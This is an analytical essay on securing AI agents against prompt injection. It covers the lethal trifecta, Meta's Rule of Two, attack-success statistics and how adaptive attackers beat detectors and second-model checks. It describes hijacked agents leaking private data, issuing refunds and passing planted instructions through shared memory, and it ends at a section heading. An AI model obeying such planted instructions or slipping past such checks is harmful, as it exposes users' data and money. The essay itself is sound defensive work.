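Misleading advice can even lead a user to run a command. Suppose she asks why a program won't start, and the agent repeats a fix it found on a stranger's web page. If she pastes the command into her terminal, it runs with all her permissions. The chance to refuse gives her some protection, but perhaps not much if she asked because she didn't understand the problem.

It follows that a company should judge an agent together with whatever consumes its output. Call the things an agent *a* can do with its own tools R(*a*), and let C(*a*) be the programs and people that act on its output without an effective check. Its total reach is then at most

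R\*(*a*) = R(*a*) ∪ R\*(*c*₁) ∪ R\*(*c*₂) ∪ … for every *c* in C(*a*)

The star on the right-hand side means that the company has to keep following the output, because a consumer may pass it on to another program. The company can stop at a person who can and does check the output, or at software that only stores it or displays it without loading outside images. The formula gives an upper limit, since a consumer that accepts only a yes or no can do much less on the agent's behalf than one that runs whatever it receives.

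The mail agent can open any customer's record and send mail to any address, but because its calls are typed, the company can limit both precisely. The reply tool could accept only a message number and text, and the harness would fill in the address of the customer who wrote. The lookup tool could open only that customer's record, once the company has verified the customer's identity. Sending replies as plain text would remove the image route.

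A hostile customer could then no longer get the agent to send him other people's records, but he could still get it to write that he is owed a refund. If a clerk checks the order before paying, that sentence does little harm. But if the accounts software pays whatever the agent's replies describe as agreed, the agent can issue refunds without a refund tool, and the £50 limit on that tool won't apply.

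## Rules for when an agent may run unattended

Two published rules turn a description of an agent's inputs and powers into a decision about whether it may run alone.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison set out the lethal trifecta in June 2025. An agent has it when it combines:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that lets an attacker's text or images reach the model;
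- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data.

He warns that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to summarise a thousand-page document from outside, compare it with private files on her computer and email the result to her team. If someone has hidden an instruction in the document to send the contents of her hard drive to a stranger, the agent has all the access it needs to carry it out.

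Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. His advice is mainly for people who connect tools from several suppliers, because each supplier can fix leaks in its own product but can't control which tools people combine. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which any stranger can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

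Meta published the Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta added the condition about changing state. *ROPE* (2026), which proposes a defence against planted instructions, counts a tool as state-changing if it alters the world outside the agent's context or sends data out of it. Paying a bill, editing a file and deleting an email all qualify. Willison welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* because his trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes a customer's order on a stranger's instruction harms the customer without leaking any data.

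If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta hopes that oversight agents will one day provide such validation, but for now it prefers human approval and conventional software guardrails. A harness that compares each refund with the order before paying seems to count as reliable validation. An unattended run with that check could therefore satisfy the rule, even though no person sees the action.

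Meta took the name and form of its rule from Chromium's Rule Of 2, which the browser's engineers added to *Chromium Docs* in 2019, according to Willison (2025). Chromium code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a programming mistake can corrupt the program's memory, which attackers can exploit to take over the program. Under the rule, an image decoder written in C++ may read pictures from the web if it runs in a sandbox, but one that reads them with high privilege must be written in a safer language.

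Chromium's engineers can remove the faulty component by rewriting it, but agent developers can't because the faulty component is the model, which every agent contains. Applied strictly to agents, Chromium's rule would allow untrusted input or high privilege, but never both. Meta's more permissive rule splits privilege into access and effect, and lets an agent that reads untrusted input keep one of them. Most of the dispute about Meta's rule concerns this split.

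### The argument for the rules

The reasoning behind both rules rests on four premises:

1. Models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
2. A hijacked agent may use any power it holds.
3. Serious harm needs a path from untrusted input, through sensitive access, to an effect.
4. Removing any one link breaks the path.

If all four hold, an agent that lacks one of the links can run unattended without exposing the company to serious harm from prompt injection. People have challenged each of the four.

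The claim that models cannot separate instructions from data may be going out of date, since Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded in a recent commissioned test of its newest models. Willison replies that in application security 99% is a failing grade, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

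1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each email has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance that at least one works. A patient attacker probably does better, because he can learn from his failures. The argument weakens as *p* falls, and Meta allows for this by applying its rule only until detection becomes reliable.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds in data, a deeper difficulty that would remain even with a much better model. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of a user who says "follow this recipe", and treats the resulting steps as authorised within the scope she delegated. Willison describes a worse case, in which a software package's documentation tells the agent to fetch model files with a named program before it runs the tests. Honest packages often include steps like this. If the program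 steals data, an agent that knew who wrote every word might still run it, because following the setup instructions was part of its job.

Assuming that a hijacked agent may use any power it holds can seem too pessimistic, since few attackers know exactly which tools a company's agent has. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar concedes that the best-known attacks are research demonstrations. He also cites a Google study of public web pages, which found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, and a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise shows growing interest among attackers but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

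The better argument for the premise is that a company can list its agent's powers in an afternoon but can't list everything a future attacker might think of. McKerchar therefore tells security teams to assume that the model will be compromised, much as they learned a decade ago to assume that some malware would get through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly separates the analysis of what can reach the agent from the analysis of what the affected process can reach afterwards.

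The surrounding software determines an agent's powers, whatever its instructions say. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. If a prompt tells an agent to show each user only the records she may see, the agent will show more if someone persuades it to. The specialists recommend that the software apply the user's permissions when it retrieves the records, before anything reaches the model.

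A company should also count the powers an agent could acquire. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the software security project OWASP, described attacks in which an agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox.

### Harm without private data

Meta originally drew the three properties as overlapping circles and marked each overlap of two as "safe". Within days, Willison objected to that label for an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state, writing that it can cause harm without access to private systems or sensitive data. He added that an exception for this pair of properties would undermine the simplicity of the rule.

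An agent might run a company's public social media account, reading strangers' comments and posting replies, with no private data to leak. An instruction planted in a comment could still make it publish a false accusation against a competitor in the company's name while no one is watching.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that property [B] covers access to any sensitive system, including systems that hold nothing private. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. He meant agents that run in a tight sandbox or in isolation from production. Meta also conceded Willison's point about the label and relabeled the overlaps in its diagram "lower risk", but it did not change the three properties.

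Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule cover this case but also makes it less clear. On his reading, the social media account probably counts as sensitive because a false post would hurt the company, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Yet Meta's diagram explains [B] with a list of private user data, company secrets, production settings, source code and other sensitive data, and a developer could reasonably decide that a public account isn't on it. The wider reading also makes two properties overlap, since the power to change a system that matters is both sensitive access and the power to change state. For damage, as opposed to theft, the rule then simplifies to whether the agent reads untrusted input and can do something that matters.

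Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, discussed this pair in a March 2026 conference talk. *Lethal Bifecta*, a wiki entry on the idea, defines it as untrusted content combined with a sensitive action, meaning one with material consequences. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, a summary of the talk, gives his two remedies. An agent that handles both private data and untrusted content may not communicate externally, and an agent that reads untrusted content needs human review for sensitive actions. These rules are harder to remember than "choose two" but also harder to misapply, because nobody has to decide whether a public account is "sensitive access".

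Fogel says research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present, but Infosecurity Magazine's report of his talk doesn't cite a study, so his remark is weak evidence. The example of the social media agent is enough to support Willison's objection without a study.

Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response, such as a distorted summary, among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule doesn't address. That ranking is reasonable for a summary of restaurant reviews but much less reasonable for a summary of a patient's referral letter.

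### Whether removing one link breaks the path

Developers often narrow a link without removing it. The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web, holds the user's private information and makes bookings. Meta classes it as lacking [C] because the user confirms every booking and the assistant may only visit addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs. A commentator annotating Meta's post noted that this restricts what the agent can pass to its tools, whereas Willison would remove external communication entirely. The restriction may be a good one, but Claude's web-fetching tool had a similar restriction when an attacker used a menu of hyperlinks to extract a user's name. A company should therefore treat a narrowed link as present until it has checked for such gaps.

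A stranger's instruction can also pass through several sessions, while the rule is applied to each session separately. Suppose one agent reads strangers' support tickets, has no private data and saves notes for other agents. A second agent, which can open and change payroll records, later reads those notes. If the company treats the notes as trusted, each session seems to satisfy the rule, even though the notes can carry a stranger's instruction to the second agent.

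The commentator raised a version of this problem when he asked whether "change state" includes an agent's own internal state. It should, at least for any memory that outlasts the session. McKerchar ranks injections by how far they spread. The mildest disappear with the session, while worse ones enter the agent's saved memory, pass to another agent that reads its output, or spread through a store that many agents share. If the company treats the saved notes as tainted, the premise still holds, because the payroll agent then has all three properties.

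### False confidence and lost products

A team whose agent satisfies the Rule of Two may stop looking for other risks, especially if the diagram labels the design "safe". Fogel calls both the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" for limiting damage but says they are not complete defences. Meta agrees, and describes its rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

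Counting an agent's properties can give false confidence, so the team should also be able to name the property its agent lacks, point to the software that removes it, and say how they would find out if somebody put it back. Bullen's talk warns that controls decay unless software keeps enforcing them. Stripe tags the services that run agents and automatically checks their outgoing connections when developers change the code. Chromium's engineers also track and openly list code that breaks their own rule, including the browser's networking process on Windows, which handles untrusted data in C++ and does not run in a sandbox by default.

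The opposite complaint is that the rule forbids the agents people want. McKerchar says customers want an agent that reads their data, understands what is happening outside and takes action, which requires all three properties. He has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Meta admits that some sought-after uses won't fit the rule easily, such as a background process where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A mail agent that works through the night is one such process.

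Strictly, the rule forbids none of these products. It makes them pay for a reliable check, and developers have several ways to bring the price down:

- **Splitting the work.** Chromium can decode a complicated image in a sandboxed process and pass only plain pixels to a more privileged one. An isolated model that reads a stranger's file and may only answer yes or no does the same for an agent.
- **Restricting what goes out.** Willison considers this by far the easiest leg of the trifecta to restrict without making the product much less useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode takes this approach, though OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says that it isn't meant for everyone because users lose some functions.
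- **Telling the agent about the policy.** *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that takes the security policy into account when it chooses its steps. On two benchmarks it completed more tasks, with less reliance on people, than earlier systems that enforced the same policies on agents unaware of them.
- **Making confirmation cheaper.** Bullen suggests collecting requests so that a person can decide on a batch, or letting a change take effect at once and offering a way to revert it.

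PRUDENTIA's results suggest that strict rules are burdensome partly because agents trigger them needlessly. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a real inbox. McKerchar found no mainstream agent harness that had adopted CaMeL, a related Google DeepMind design in which a policy engine outside the model allows or blocks each action the model proposes. Bullen's *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* describes containment as a third option for teams that feel forced either to accept the risk or to severely limit their agents. This option is available mainly to companies that can build the controls themselves.

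### A decision table

The table below combines the rules with the ladder of reach. An agent's row depends on its total reach, which includes the reach of anything that acts on its output without an effective check. "Unattended if" means the agent may run unattended only if software enforces the stated limit. "Supervised" means a person approves every action that could do serious harm. Italics mark verdicts and limits that no source states and that are inferred from the argument.

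| Total reach | Trusted input only | Untrusted input, no private data | Untrusted input and private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended if the display loads nothing from outside |
| 2. Read-only tools | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended if lookups cannot carry data to outside machines |
| 3. Narrow tools | Unattended *if actions are small or reversible* | Unattended *if actions are small or reversible* | Unattended if the harness controls recipients *and caps amounts* |
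| 4. Commands, no network | Unattended *if the agent works on a copy* | Unattended if the sandbox holds nothing that matters | *Unattended if a person reviews whatever leaves the sandbox* |
| 5. Commands and network | Unattended *if downloads come only from reviewed sources* | Unattended if the sandbox is isolated *and its traffic limited* | Supervised |
| 6. Commands, network and credentials | Unattended *if changes are reversible* | *Supervised* | Supervised |

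Meta's rule would allow everything in the trusted column to run unattended, because property [A] is missing. Meta's example of an internal coding agent that changes production systems but reads only material filtered by author belongs at the bottom of that column. The limits in the lower four cells go beyond the rule and guard against mistakes. The limit on downloads also keeps the agent's input trusted, since an agent that fetches a stranger's package and reads its documentation no longer belongs in the trusted column.

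In the column for untrusted input without private data, the top two cells follow from the rule, since the agent can at most read strangers' text and answer. The sandbox on the fourth rung comes from Ayzenberg. For the fifth, Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the open web from a restrictive sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. The traffic limit is an addition, because an agent with a free connection can attack or spam other people's machines even when its owner has nothing to lose. For an agent with narrow tools, Bullen would send any sensitive action to a person. The table allows small or reversible actions without this step, which seems consistent with his aim. On the bottom rung, the credentials give access to a system that presumably matters, so the agent has all three properties even if it never sees a private file.

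When private data is also present, the two supervised cells follow directly from the trifecta and Meta's rule. Text and lookups are limited because researchers have shown that data can leak through images and web addresses. For narrow tools, Meta allows new mail to trusted recipients, and *ROPE* accepts a value in a state-changing call only if it comes from the user or from a party the user explicitly designated. The cap on amounts is an inference. So is the requirement that a person inspect the results of commands run without a network, because a stranger may have influenced those results.

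*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of agents that do security work, supports the table's general pattern. It considers full autonomy reasonable for sandboxed benchmarks, low-risk analysis and offline reports, but says that real security work often requires approval. Practice falls far short of this advice. People monitor the run in 8% of the surveyed workflows, take part in decisions in 5%, and work interactively with the agent in 3%, although many of the systems can affect real machines.

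### Meta's three remedies for the mail agent

The mail agent belongs on the third rung, in the column for untrusted input and private data. The company can try, in turn, the three ways Meta offers to make its own Email-Bot safe, each of which removes one property.

A company could restrict the agent to trustworthy senders, which removes the untrusted input. The agent could still tell forty customers about a delay when a warehouse manager asks it to, but clerks would again have to handle the customers' own mail.

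The company could remove the agent's access to customer records. The agent could then explain the returns policy and give the opening hours, but it couldn't tell customers where their parcels are, which many of them ask. Removing the records also leaves more risk than Meta's label suggests. The agent could still write to any address, so a planted instruction could make it send fraudulent invoices from the company's domain. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the mail account is a sensitive system, so the agent still has property [B]. The messages are also private, and if several customers' mail shares a session, one customer could ask for another's complaint.

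Or it could restrict what the agent sends. Meta allows new emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has validated the draft. With validation, the agent keeps every function but can't send replies at night or on weekends, so a reply it drafts on Friday evening waits for a clerk on Monday. The clerk must also spend time on each message, and the protection depends on how carefully she checks it.

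Customers are not in the trusted group, but an agent can reply to them without leaking data if they are entitled to what it sends. Even a dishonest customer is entitled to see his own order, so lookup and reply tools that are limited to the verified sender meet the condition, provided that each message gets its own session and the company's instructions and notes in that session contain no secrets.

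This version can run unattended, but it is less convenient. The agent can't write to the courier about a lost parcel, help a customer who writes from a new address, or answer a daughter who asks about her father's order, so those cases wait for a clerk. The scheme also depends on how the company verifies senders, because a thief who controls a customer's mailbox will pass as the customer. And it doesn't stop the agent from promising an undeserved refund, so the company must still check payments separately against the order records.

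### Harm without an attacker

Everything so far assumes that somebody is trying to misuse the agent, and Meta doesn't offer its rule as protection against the agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only its owner's instructions lacks property [A], so the rule lets it run alone with full access to production, even though it could delete something there by accident. Software that looks for attacks may not help. McKerchar points out that tools monitoring a company's machines won't flag a legitimate agent's command to delete the wrong directory, because the command isn't malicious.

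These cases need a second condition, based on the action itself. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Software then refuses the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. McKerchar draws a similar line, with automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that companies can already give agents more autonomy for actions that are reversible, verifiable and bounded. This is a sensible design argument, but the paper reports no new experiment.

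The condition can be put as a sum. Let *d* be the most harm that one action can leave behind after the company has undone what it can, and let *n* be the largest number of actions the agent can take before software stops it. The company then sets *L*, the loss it is prepared to bear from one run, and lets the agent work alone only if

*n* × *d* ≤ *L*

The £50 limit caps the loss per refund, *d*, but not the number of refunds, *n*. An agent that misreads its instructions could pay two hundred refunds in a night and lose £10,000 without exceeding the limit. If the harness stops it after ten refunds, the most it can lose is £500.

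Backups reduce *d* for deleted files, but only if the agent can't delete the backups too. Help Net Security describes guidance that calls for unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Somebody also has to notice the error while the old copy still exists. Even then, restoring a price list on Monday doesn't reverse the sales the company made at the wrong prices over the weekend.

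Other actions cannot be undone. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that can roll back an agent's changes but cannot reverse sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. It recommends human approval for irreversible external actions, and notes that the agent can then work no faster than people respond.

If the company applied that advice to every email, the mail agent could no longer run unattended overnight. The size of the possible damage is a better dividing line. If the agent quotes the wrong delivery date, a second email can correct it and the customer loses little, but if it tells a violent former husband where a customer now lives, no later email can undo the harm. The company can let the agent send delivery dates by itself and keep home addresses out of its replies.

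## How well models resist planted instructions

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two both assume that an attacker can hijack the model. If models always ignored planted instructions, the company's mail agent could read strangers' messages, open any record and write to anyone, and the company would only have to guard against the agent's own mistakes. Developers have reported steadily falling attack success rates, down to zero in some tests. How far a company can rely on these figures depends on how the testers obtained them.

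### How a test works

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction where the agent will read it, and decides in advance what counts as a successful attack. For the mail agent, the task might be to answer a question about a late parcel, and the planted instruction might ask for another customer's address. The attack succeeds if the agent asks to send a reply containing that address, but not if it only mentions the instruction and carries on with its task.

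*CodeIPI*, published on a UK government software site, tests whether coding agents resist planted instructions. In the April 2026 version, the agent has a shell and Python and works through 45 samples, of which 35 contain planted instructions and 10 are harmless. It runs in a container with no network connection that holds canaries, dummy secrets that reveal whether the agent has followed a planted instruction. The harmless samples check for false alarms, because an agent that treated every file as an attack would resist everything but be useless. None of the models raised a false alarm. With only 35 attacks, though, the test could easily miss a rare weakness.

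Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, but this figure is easy to misread. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported successes as a percentage of all attempts. A rate of 1% could mean that every attempt worked in one environment out of 100 and none worked in the others, or that one attempt in 100 worked in each environment. In the second case, an attacker who kept trying would get through everywhere.

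### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many researchers test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. Such a test takes little effort to run and repeat, and is useful for comparing two versions of the same model. But real attackers can study the defence and change their approach when an attack fails.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose for each defence the kind of attacker they thought most likely to beat it. Some attackers were programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised it. Others were people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure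 none had merely fooled the scoring software.

The developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

- **Changes to the prompt.** Two defences arrange the prompt so that the model concentrates on the user's task. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time.
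- **Training on known attacks.** The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model with this kind of training, had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark. The adaptive rate was 96%.
- **Detectors.** Four separate classifiers scan text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time on a task the attacker doesn't know about and compares the two runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing of this check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew all about it.

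On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human competitors together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates do not predict how often attacks on the mail agent would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests gave the attacker information that few outsiders would have, such as a detector's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Developers have also replaced the models involved. The gap between 1% and 95% for the same defence is the more lasting result, because it means that a company can learn very little about a determined attacker from a low rate against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

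The researchers are more hopeful about training a model against new attacks generated as it learns. In earlier work on image recognition, this made models meaningfully robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The most favourable evidence for current models comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the latest public versions as of 17 July, on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario 10 times, making 720 attempts. Outside a test, each successful attack would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as a data leak or a fraudulent payment.

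Codex's Auto-review, like auto mode, has a second model check actions. Trajectory Labs also ran the agents without those checks.

| Models | Setting | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If the average of 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two successes without auto mode and zero with it is too small to show that auto mode helped. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the runs without it. The low success rate therefore seems to be due mostly to the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successes with full access and 42 with Auto-review,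 a fall of about 70% that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic paid for this test of its own product against a competitor's, and it decided what to commission and whether to publish the results. That doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The choice of attacks is a more serious limit. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This was fair because every tested model faced unfamiliar attacks, but nobody adapted an attack to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The test therefore resembles the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise. (Carlini, a lead author of their paper, also contributed to Anthropic's article.) An attacker who practised on Opus 5 would probably do better, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

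The comparison with Codex may already be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own simple software, which lacked the safeguards in each company's browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, so its overall rate may overstate the risk in OpenAI's complete product.

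Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, Rehberger reported a successful attack on auto mode. Willison came to agree with a commenter that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. A test that counts only how often a model follows planted instructions would not measure that kind of risk.

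### How repeated attempts add up

At the Trajectory Labs rates, the formula for *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 12 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| 5.83% | 51% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 19.03% | 92% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If each email has a 5.83% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once with a dozen emails. At 0.09%, a dozen emails will almost certainly fail, but a thousand, which cost very little to send, will more likely than not include one that succeeds.

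The formula can't be applied directly to a result of zero, because zero successes in a test do not mean that the true rate is zero. Statisticians instead ask how high the rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

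*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the perfect score does not show that the model can withstand a persistent attacker.

Even the 0.4% bound may be too low, because the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run 10 times each. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again in the same scenario, so nine repeats add less information than nine new scenarios would. If the repeats add nothing, *n* is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. This bound is on the share of situations in which a model might be vulnerable, and an attacker who found one such situation could keep using it.

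Repeated attacks on an older model succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time, while ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred 63%. For independent attempts, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The gap is probably due to differences between scenarios. Attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios but kept failing in others, where repetition achieves little.

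When scenarios differ in this way, the formula overstates the chance of success for an attacker who only repeats fixed attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, the average chance of a success within 12 attempts could be anywhere from 5.83%, if the same few attacks always worked and the others never did, to 51%, if every attack had the same chance of working.

Two other departures from independence favour the attacker. He may learn from earlier attempts, giving the fiftieth a better chance than the first. And because many companies use the same model, he can practise on his own copy of the agent, where nobody else sees his failures, and then send the company only the message that worked.

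A much larger test could support a stronger claim. Suppose the company wants an attacker who makes a thousand attempts to have at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt must then be no higher than about 0.005%, and supporting that claim would take roughly 58,000 independent test attempts with no successes. The result would still cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

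### Figures in the system cards

Developers publish results from their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

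OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train Astra. This is close to the kind of training that Nasr and colleagues consider promising, so the improvement is probably real. However, the test may overstate Astra's resistance if its attacks resemble those used in training. A second test is more informative because it used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its public competitions. OpenAI estimates from this test that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

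Anthropic has also used Gray Swan's tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate if each scenario counts as one trial. The two companies may have used different attacks and settings, so comparing 8.5% with 2.0% does not establish which company's model is safer.

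Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model, the September 2026 successor to Opus 5, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the card. But in tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusing a malicious user and ignoring a planted instruction are different abilities, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

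The company might prefer a cheaper model for routine mail. Developers claim progress with these models too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes such gains in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. The company would still need figures for the exact model it plans to use, because it can learn little about Haiku from a test of Opus 5.

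The figures also need to match the kind of work the agent will do. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model's coding rate is probably higher because the test was harder, rather than because the model is less resistant.

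The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more. In OpenAI's internal test, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, though TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. Trajectory Labs measured a success rate of 19.03% with full access. In another OpenAI test, agents doing a browsing task came across a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke the behaviour, so 52% is no more typical than 3.77%. These rates depend on the test as much as on the model, so no single one is a sound basis for choosing a model.

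A model that resists planted instructions can still cause harm through careless mistakes, which Astra's 99.79% doesn't measure. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely, but under the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, 3.0% of runs ended in an unauthorised transaction, a data leak or another unintended outcome. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.

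### Low stakes and guarantees

An optimist could conclude from this evidence that prompt injection has become a manageable nuisance for the best models. Willison quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who joked that the company should have titled its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta". A sceptic could reply that each new test shows only that older attacks no longer work. Willison had predicted that coding agents would cause a disaster on the scale of the Challenger explosion in 2026, though he said he would dearly like to be wrong. After reading Anthropic's results, he resolved to work harder on keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

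When the stakes are low, the optimists have the better case. Suppose the mail agent receives a thousand hostile messages a year, and each successful one costs the company a wrongful refund of at most £50. The expected loss is the number of messages times the success rate times the cost of each success. That is at most £200 a year at a success rate of 0.4%, and at most £2,000 at 4%. The calculation holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as the average success rate is right. Many companies would accept that loss to have a service that answers customers at night.

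The estimate could also be badly wrong because it relies on an average rate. If an attacker finds a message that works every time, all thousand messages could succeed, and the loss would be £50,000. Better models make successful attacks less frequent but don't limit the loss from them, so the company would depend on the harness to stop the agent after ten refunds, as it would if the agent had misread its instructions.

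Sceptics are right that a model's resistance to planted instructions is not enough when a single successful attack is unacceptable. No test so far comes close to showing that an attacker with unlimited attempts will fail. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that designers could eliminate models' tendency to confuse data with instructions. Falling attack success rates don't contradict this view, because training can make the confusion less frequent without removing its cause.

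The premise behind the rules therefore still holds for determined attackers, though the best models now make casual attacks much less likely to succeed. The company can reasonably rely on a well-tested model to ignore most attempts to talk the mail agent into a small refund. But it should rely on the restricted lookup tool, not the model, to keep one customer's home address from another, because the tool's restrictions hold however many messages an attacker sends.

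## What approval by a person or a second model adds

When a company can't restrict a tool that precisely, Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision by a person or another reliable check instead. How much this protects the company depends on how often the reviewer stops a harmful action. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users decide all day whether to approve its actions.

### How people answer permission prompts

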